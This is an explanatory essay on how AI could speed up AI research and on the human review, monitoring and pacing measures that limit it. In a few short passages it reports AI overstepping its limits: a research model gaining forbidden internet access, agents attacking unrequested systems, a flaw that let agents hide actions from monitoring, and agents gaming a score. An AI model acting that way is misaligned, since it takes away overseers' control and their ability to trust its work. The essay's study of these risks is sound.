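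The forecasters had anticipated a version of this. Suppose that carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up. If AI is much better than people at choosing experiments, research could still go more than twice as fast, because it would need fewer experiments. Newman accepts this can happen but doubts that better choices can make up for every slow activity. He also expects AI to develop good judgement about experiments well after it learns to run them.

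Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the essay on slow corporations, replied that the milestones already account for the objection, because a "superhuman AI researcher" has to outperform human researchers at every task, including whichever one would otherwise slow the research. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman withdrew his expectation that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI had reached each milestone.

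The disagreement then shifted to an earlier question, how long it will take to build a system with no weak spots. That is harder than building one that writes excellent code, so it may take longer. Newman would now watch how quickly AI improves at messy tasks whose results nobody can check automatically. He also points out that nobody seems to have published a full list of the work that goes into making a new model, such as designing tests, collecting data and building simulated training environments.

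Greenblatt's reply works for bottlenecks caused by a lack of skill, but human approval isn't one. An AI system can be better than any person at judging an experiment and still have to wait because company rules require a person's approval. At 250 times the usual pace, a year's progress takes about a day and a half. If people then needed one day to approve each year's worth of progress, the pace would fall to about 148 times the usual. The forecast's speed-ups therefore assume that companies let AI make decisions as well as do research.

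In another reply, a commenter argues that only a shortage of computing power could hold back research by such capable systems. If the thousand best mathematicians each had a billion copies working a thousand times faster, mathematics would probably advance more than a thousand times faster, since it needs few experiments. AI research depends more on experiments, which take computing power. The commenter guesses that the median employee of an AI company gets about a tenth as much out of a given amount of computing power as the best one does. An AI system that was two such tenfold gaps ahead of the best employee might then get 100 times as much out of it as that employee.

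In the 100-hour project, that would cut the wait for experiments to 24 minutes. But the figure comes from extending a guess about differences between humans far beyond the human range. A perfect choice of experiments may not be 100 times as useful as a good one, and one of Forethought's interviewees thought that choosing experiments close to optimally would be little better than what competent researchers already do.

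One reply to Newman's second post is an argument from symmetry. A company with 300 mediocre researchers who thought 100 times more slowly would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI, even with the same computing power. So a company with many excellent, very fast researchers should progress much faster.

The effects of slower and faster researchers aren't symmetrical, though, just as the effects of older and newer computers weren't for Intel's engineers. In the 100-hour project, researchers who were 100 times slower would need 5,050 hours, about 50 times as long as before. Researchers who were 100 times faster would still need 50.5 hours, so the project would go only about twice as fast. A larger gain again depends on whether fast researchers could make do with fewer experiments.

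### The strength of the feedback loop

Better AI models can also help researchers make the next models even better. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model this loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to work out when it would lead to a *self-sustaining acceleration*, by which they mean that AI systems are enough to keep speeding up progress while the supply of human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stays the same.

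The loop starts with algorithmic efficiency, which is higher the less computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and more research makes the algorithms more efficient. Each link has an elasticity, and multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop:

loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

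If the strength is 0.6, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to a further 0.6 per cent, then 0.36 per cent, and so on. The total approaches 2.5 per cent, so the loop multiplies an outside improvement by 2.5 but can't keep itself going. If the strength is above 1, each round adds more than the one before.

The strengths of the links multiply together, so one weak link is enough to hold back the loop. If AI could write any program but could not judge which experiments to run, research might still be short of human labour. As AI labour became abundant, adding more would then help less and less, which would weaken the link from capability to research effort.

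Amdahl's formula shows how this could work. Suppose the loop would have a strength of 1.5 if AI did all the research, but people still do a step that takes 10 per cent of the original time. Speeding up the machine further then helps only in proportion to its current share of the time. That share starts at 90 per cent, so the loop starts at a strength of 1.35 and accelerates. Once the machine step is 4.5 times faster, its share has fallen to two-thirds and the loop's strength to 1. Research is then 3.3 times as fast as at the start, and the acceleration ends.

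If machine work could easily replace some of the human work (*r* near 0 in the earlier formula), the machine's share would stay at 90 per cent and the acceleration would continue. The effect of human oversight on the loop therefore depends on the same unknown quantity as its effect on a single job, but an error in estimating that quantity is far more serious for the loop.

Once the strength is below 1, the pace of progress starts to fall unless people or computing power are added from outside. In the chip example, growth settled at ten times its old rate because each doubling took only as much work as the last, whereas Cunningham and colleagues allow for ideas becoming harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also finds that if people keep doing essential tasks, growth slows as they become the limiting factor.

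### Nine per cent against fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues give rough estimates for the three links. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate from past models that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point would then have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

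To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the older model gave researchers no clear benefit, and that the fourfold gain in output reported by Anthropic's staff has all come since then. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point, which puts the strength of the loop at a little under 0.6. To reach the threshold, staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over the same 16 points.

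The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and if staff overestimated as much as the developers in METR's 2025 trial, the 9 per cent falls to about 6 per cent. The survey also covers only people's own output, but research effort includes computing power too. If researchers' salaries are about a third of research costs, as in one estimate for model training in the paper, 9 per cent more output from staff adds only about 3 per cent to research effort.

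But an average over 16 points may not show a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 points, it would average about 19 per cent per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been increasing, so the next few points could matter more than the last 16.

The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate in the paper is that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. With nothing else changed, that would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent. Another estimate, of 2.5-fold growth, would raise the threshold to about 18 per cent. OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. This suggests that research inputs have been growing faster than the calculation assumes, which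 would also raise the threshold.

In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is still useful because it shows that a laboratory would need to measure how much faster its research goes with each new model, with staff and computing power held constant. Surveys and counts of merged code don't measure this.

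### More copies or faster ones

Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't hold for the enormous numbers of AI researchers that automation would make possible. A second team that makes the same discovery as the first adds little, unlike a second factory, which can double the supply of a product.

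Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, imagines a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could manage this in ten minutes, because somebody has to find improvements, install them, test them and then build on the results. At any given time, useful research is therefore limited by whichever is scarcer:

effective research = the smaller of (research inputs, the amount that can usefully work in parallel)

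Better tools can raise the number of AI researchers a project can use at once. An accurate simulator would let engineers test many changes to a factory at the same time, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents lets a project use more of them. If such tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the standard forecasts still hold. If they improve more slowly, accelerating growth may arrive later. If they improve only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

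Faster thinking avoids part of this problem, because one researcher can finish a chain of reasoning sooner without having to coordinate with anyone. Trammell's argument applies mainly to the 30 copies in Forethought's scenario, not to their 30-fold speed.

Experiments are also sequential, because each step of a training run starts from the result of the last. More chips allow more runs at once, but Trammell says that only advances such as faster chips would shorten each run. If researchers think 30 times faster, the 100-hour project takes about 52 hours. If the experiments also run 30 times faster, it takes 13 hours, with 10 for human review and 3 for everything else.

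Human review adds another serial step, which neither change shortens. The copies can't start work that depends on the reviewer's decision, although they can prepare for each possible outcome. Faster machines therefore avoid Trammell's limit but reach the limit set by human review sooner.

Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed research problem for a fixed time, to see when the extra agents start to repeat each other's work. If some groups also had to get a person's approval at intervals, the same experiment could measure how much that slows them down. Results on a small, well-defined problem might not carry over to a whole laboratory, but they would be better than more guesses.

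### A single jump or a lasting acceleration

The researchers in Forethought's interviews mostly described a jump in the pace of research. If automation makes research ten times as fast and the pace stays there, each decade's worth of progress takes a year. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the second decade's worth would take less than a year, and the third even less. A company could have a very large jump without lasting acceleration, and the first months would look much the same with or without it.

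A jump can also come from AI improving only part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary computations that each use half of the computing power. If AI reduces one to almost nothing, the total falls by about half and then stops falling. They call this a "growth spurt" and expect such spurts where results are easy to check, as when AI makes existing code run faster. Progress would look self-reinforcing until the other half of the work limited it.

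Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time it takes to go round the feedback loop once the *generation time*. Growth can become infinite in a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's equation, only if the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough. Ord thinks this very unlikely, since some steps will always take a minimum time. If each trip round the loop improves AI by the same proportion, a minimum generation time leads to steady exponential growth. He expects the growth rate to climb from human speed to machine speed, stay there for a while, and then fall as AI approaches some limit.

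A rule that people must approve each new generation would set such a minimum. That requirement alone might not slow progress much by ordinary standards. If each generation took a month, including approval, and was twice as capable as the last, AI would become about 4,000 times as capable in a year. The rule would prevent Yudkowsky's infinite growth but still leave people very little time to understand what they were approving.

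*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) considers a company that moves some of its AI labour from research to other work such as oversight. Moving a constant share delays an explosion in AI capability but doesn't prevent it. If half of the AI labour went into oversight from the start, the explosion would take at most twice as long, on the usual assumption that doubling research labour no more than doubles progress. The share has to keep rising to turn the explosion into exponential growth. On the paper's central estimates, it would need to be 47 per cent when AI is ten times as capable as today and 85 per cent when it is a thousand times as capable.

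Those figures are for AI labour, which grows along with the research it checks. The number of human reviewers at a company doesn't grow just because its models improve. If every result still needed their approval, they would slow the research down more and more. If the company asked for their approval only once per generation, and each generation brought a larger improvement than the last, they would be approving changes that were harder and harder to check.

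## Ways of shortening the human step and what they cost

When human reviewers can't keep up with AI, a company can have them check only a sample of the work, have an AI reviewer check it first, send them only the riskiest items, or let the AI continue until someone stops it. The time saved is easy to see. The harm comes mostly from mistakes that a full review would have caught, and it can grow much faster than output.

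### Reading one change in ten

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team accepts 100 code changes a day, 2 per cent of them faulty, and a reviewer who reads them all catches 80 per cent of the faults. Of the 2 faults a day, 0.4 escape. Faster agents then raise output to 1,000 changes a day, but the reviewer still reads only 100, chosen at random. The day's work now contains 20 faults. The reviewer sees 2 of them on average and catches 1.6, so 18.4 escape. That is 46 times as many escaped faults for 10 times the output.

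Some of that rise would happen under full review too. If people read all 1,000 changes as carefully as before, they would miss 4 faults a day, ten times as many as originally. Reading only a sample multiplies that number by another 4.6.

In return, the 900 unread changes can go live as soon as an agent finishes them. If a change takes 5 minutes to read, the team also saves 75 hours of reading a day, but 14.4 more faults escape. By Lijo's break-even rule, sampling saves time overall only if an escaped fault takes less than about 5.2 hours to deal with. A misplaced button probably takes less than that, but a fault that sends thousands of customers the wrong bill takes far longer.

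A random sample is more useful for measuring faults than for catching them. In 20 working days the reviewer would find about 32 faults, or about 64 if the agents became twice as error-prone. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, so the team would know within a month that something had changed.

Sampling can miss rare faults for a long time. Any one fault has only an 8 per cent chance of being both sampled and noticed, so the reviewer would see a kind of fault that occurs once a month only about once a year. If an agent keeps making the same mistake, it will probably have made it at least nine times by the time the reviewer first notices.

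A team that doesn't want to read less of the code can accept fewer proposed changes, which is one of the options in *The final bottleneck*. The essay also mentions OpenClaw, an open-source project that had more than 2,500 proposed changes waiting in February 2026. In projects with backlogs like this, many changes are too out of date to merge by the time anyone reviews them, so the work that went into them is lost anyway.

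### Letting an AI reviewer go first

An AI reviewer can read all 1,000 changes before any person does. If it catches a third of the faults and the agents fix them, 13.3 remain. The human reviewer still reads 100 changes, which now contain 1.3 faults, and catches 1.1 of them. In total, 12.3 faults escape instead of 18.4.

Anthropic tested its own automated reviewer on past code and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, before they went live. The result is encouraging because these bugs had already got past whatever checks Anthropic used at the time, and the bugs that people miss are the ones that matter here. But the company gives no figure for false alarms, and bugs serious enough to cause an incident may be easier or harder to spot than the rest.

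False alarms could use up much of the saving. If the AI reviewer also flagged 5 per cent of the changes that had no fault, it would raise 49 false alarms a day along with 6.7 real ones. Investigating them all would take a person more than half of the day's 100 readings. The agents could investigate the flags instead, which would take only machine time, but then no person would check whether they had dismissed a real fault.

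People may also read less carefully when they know that a machine has already approved something. How much this matters depends on how much they were reading before. In the earlier example, a team makes 100 changes a day and a person reads every one. Putting an AI reviewer before that person cuts escaped faults from 0.4 a day to 0.27, provided the person still catches 80 per cent of the remaining faults. If the person catches less than 70 per cent, more than 0.4 faults escape a day, and the team would have been better off without the AI reviewer.

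When people read 100 of 1,000 changes a day, over-reliance on the AI reviewer makes little difference. Even if they caught nothing, 13.3 faults would escape, fewer than the 18.4 that escape without the AI reviewer. Over-reliance is therefore most damaging where people read everything, and a sensible organisation will have kept full review for the work where mistakes do the most harm.

There is some experimental evidence that people trust AI too much. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, consultants did worse with GPT-4's help on a task that didn't suit it, but they were using AI to produce an answer, not reviewing someone else's work after a machine had passed it. The software company that He and colleagues studied is closer to that situation. Human comments became rarer there as automated reviews spread, but reviewers also had more changes to read and may have been short of time.

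Machines may have the same weakness, since the AI reviewer in Lijo's small test checked less when told that errors were rare.

A firm could measure how seeing an AI's verdict affects its own reviewers by planting known faults in some changes and showing the verdict to a random half of the reviewers. If that half caught fewer of the planted faults than the other half, the firm would know from the difference how much of the AI reviewer's contribution it was losing.

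Reviewers might also catch a smaller share of faults even if they are just as careful. *The final bottleneck* points out that a change which reaches a person would already have passed the toughest review the best machine can give. Any faults left would be ones the machine could not detect, and some of those will be hard for people to find too. If the person's catch rate fell from 80 to 60 per cent for this reason, the team with 100 changes a day would let through 0.53 faults instead of 0.27.

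The essay also objects that machines can't be accountable for what they make, so people have to understand the output. It warns of an arrangement in which machines write and review everything and people "rubber stamp in the morning". It compares this to the textile industry, where responsibility for bad cloth moved from the individual weaver to the factory, which simply replaced the cloth. Replacing a faulty product would be tolerable for a cheap app but much less so for a payroll system, because new software doesn't undo a month of wrong payments.

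### Choosing what people read

The reviewer catches more faults if the 100 changes they read are the ones most likely to be faulty. Suppose a ranking by risk puts half of the 20 faults among those 100 changes. The reviewer catches 8 of those 10, so 12 of the 20 escape. For this to happen, the changes the reviewer reads must be nine times as likely to be faulty as the ones left unread (10 per cent against 1.1 per cent).

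A firm can combine the ranking with an AI reviewer, but the gain depends on whether they find different faults. If the ranking works as well on the faults the AI reviewer misses as on the others, 13.3 faults remain after the AI review, the 100 changes a person reviews contain half of them, and 8 escape. If the AI reviewer only catches faults in changes that the ranking would have sent to a person anyway, 10.7 escape, little better than with ranking alone. The second case is a real danger when the same AI model does both jobs, because a change that the model passes in review will probably also get a low risk score.

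| Arrangement, with 1,000 changes a day | Faults that escape each day |
|---|---|
| A person reads 100 at random | 18.4 |
| AI review first, then a person reads 100 at random | 12.3 |
| A person reads the 100 riskiest | 12.0 |
| AI review and ranking, overlapping as far as possible | 10.7 |
| AI review and ranking, working independently | 8.0 |
| A person reads all 1,000 | 4.0 |

Even the better combination lets through twice as many faults as full human review. To match full review, the AI reviewer would have to catch two-thirds of the faults instead of one-third, if the ranking still sent half of the remaining faults to a person.

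Ranking also leaves the other 900 changes unread, so the reviewer won't find out if the agents start making a new kind of mistake in work that looks safe. A random sample could catch it. The team could use 20 of the 100 readings for a random sample of the low-ranked changes. If faults are spread evenly among the top 100, this would let through 1.4 more faults a day and find one among the low-ranked changes about once a week. The team would miss many more faults than the sample found, but sampling may be the only way to learn that the ranking has stopped working.

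A risk score should also account for how much harm a fault could do. A change with a 1 per cent chance of losing the firm a million dollars deserves attention before one with a 10 per cent chance of spoiling a menu.

Automated review and ranking both depend on the software having access to all the work. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research found a weakness at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from its monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. People who review only what a monitor passes to them can't catch actions that the monitor missed.

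### When the machine is faster than its supervisors

Under supervision with power to stop, the harm from a job that goes badly depends on how fast the machine works and how long people take to respond:

harm before the stop = harm per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to act)

On 1 August 2012 the brokerage firm Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended trading. The software involved was an ordinary program that split up customers' orders and sent them to stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the events. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

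A technician had installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept buying and selling. It turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back.

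Senior staff noticed the positions building up as soon as the market opened. But the monitoring tool gave no alerts and didn't display the firm's limits, so a person watching it had to know them already. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy. The unwanted shares collected in an account that held positions from several sources, and staff couldn't quickly tell where these ones came from. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its engineers searched for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

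The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped the trading when positions exceeded it. If the positions grew at an even pace, they grew by about $148 million a minute, and an automatic stop would have halted trading after about a second. A well-prepared person who needed one minute to halt it would have left Knight with about $148 million of unwanted positions, 74 times the limit but far less than the $6.65 billion Knight actually had.

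A human check before the market opened might have prevented the loss. The SEC thought a second technician checking the installation could have spotted the missed server. Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails that morning, starting about an hour and a half before trading, that named the program and the error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Knight had left out a short human step when installing new code, an occasional job where the delay would hardly have mattered.

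Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in the first case the SEC (2013) had brought under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. Among other things, the rule requires controls that block orders above preset limits before they reach an exchange. People still choose the limits and decide when to restart after a stop, but they no longer have to react in time to block those orders themselves.

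Automatic limits have drawbacks too. A limit that is too tight halts good work until a person clears it, which brings back the human step, and one that is too loose lets harm build up. Automatic limits also work only on things a program can count. The dollar value of unwanted shares is easy to count, but no simple limit would catch an AI agent that was slowly making a firm's code harder to maintain or drawing wrong conclusions from its experiments.

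### Leaving the loop where results are measurable

Some researchers think people should step aside wherever a program can score the result. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that Karpathy, an AI researcher, spent months adjusting his setup for training GPT-2, a small early language model, by hand. He then let an agent work on it overnight. The agent found improvements he had overlooked, including some that interacted in ways a person could easily miss.

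Karpathy's advice to researchers is to "remove yourself as the bottleneck" where success can be measured objectively. He also thinks people at the leading laboratories trust their own intuition too much.

Letting an agent choose the next experiment could save a lot of time. Suppose an experiment takes 5 minutes and the researcher checks in once an hour to choose the next one. In a ten-hour night, that gives 10 experiments. An agent that reads the score and chooses for itself can run 120. All of the gain comes from removing the waits, because the agent is no faster than before.

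One of Anthropic's regular tests shows how well suited AI is to this kind of work. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real gains in training speed, because they depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves.

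In both of these examples, people still did part of the human step by setting the goal and the checks in advance, but they gave up approving the work along the way. This is a good trade if the score measures what they want and a bad result wastes only a night. If there is a way to raise the score that nobody intended, an agent will probably find it sooner by running 120 experiments instead of 10, so it makes sense to keep back a second test that the agent never sees.

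Karpathy doesn't expect the gains to carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure. "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse," he says. Much of what people oversee is hard to measure. For example, a program can't easily score whether a change makes a product confusing, or whether an AI system is behaving well for the right reasons.

### Letting oversight set the pace

Others want to slow AI down until people can keep up. The most prominent case for this is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of Anthropic. He argues for this because AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because agents at several companies have attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. By "pacing" he means that training continues, but companies take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have done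 so.

He thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of the day couldn't act or deceive coherently, so studying their safety was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn from today's models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes even an extra year or two of work on them, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

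In November, Amodei proposed legislation that includes a speed limit on AI systems building their own successors (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Anthropic has begun with a voluntary version, and now waits 14 days before it uses a new model to help improve future ones (Gangwar, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, 2026). A legally required wait might be 60 to 90 days (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

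A wait of this kind slows development little now but would slow it much more if AI sped up the rest of the work, as Amdahl's formula implies. If each new model takes six months to build, a 14-day wait makes the cycle at most 8 per cent longer and a 90-day wait about 50 per cent longer. The real delay would be smaller, because researchers can continue working with the previous model during the wait. But if AI cut the building time to almost nothing, the wait would take up nearly the whole cycle. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 rounds a year in which a new model helps to build the next, while a 90-day wait allows 4. If every round doubled the models' abilities, 4 rounds would multiply them by 16 and 26 rounds by about 67 million. A 14-day wait would therefore guarantee a little time for review but would hardly limit a fast feedback loop.

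### Two interruptions in 2026

Safety work has already held up training at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The Straits Times reports that training resumed on 1 October, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days.

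During those 11 days, faster computers could have brought the next model closer only by shortening the pause. People decided when to end it, but they were waiting for safety work, and OpenAI used AI agents for part of that work. Teams of agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found flaws that the company hadn't known about, which it fixed before restarting. It also blocked internet access.

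Anthropic's interruption is longer and did not follow a particular incident. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company has put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits what people want). Pretraining, the first stage of training, moved from November to January. Other research can continue during such a delay, so the company won't necessarily fall a full six weeks behind.

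A six-week delay could still use up half the lead of a company that is three months ahead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a round-up of hostile reactions, quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial", since the leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

### The dispute over slowing down

Anthropic raised the main objection to slowing down before its critics did. In June 2026 it wrote that a pause by one laboratory would mostly change who was in front, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers used it to catch up. It would want companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. This is hard because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. The Council on Foreign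 Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control and argues that the AI race can't slow down.

Governments have given little sign that they would cooperate with a slowdown. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September essay, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's leadership called the idea a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's terms make Chinese support less likely. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that he wants tight limits on selling advanced chips to China so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead.

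Another objection is that rules on pace could protect the companies that ask for them. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who says that large laboratories can afford the lawyers to shape such rules and keep newcomers out. He also asks who would supervise the officials with the power to stop a model. Anthropic raised $81 billion in a stock market listing less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay, so it has an interest in rules that its rivals would find harder to meet. But a company with new shareholders also has reasons not to delay its own product, and Anthropic did delay its product.

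Other critics think the measures are too weak. Common Dreams quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers even a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks AI can be built safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he finds no good argument for that belief in Amodei's essay. He also doubts that required tests and risk reports would stop a company that treated them as a formality.

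Zvi welcomes the promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but says the laboratories have not fully kept it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. A fourteen-day waiting period is short for examining a new model even with full access, and evaluators who spend part of it asking for records will have less time to read them.
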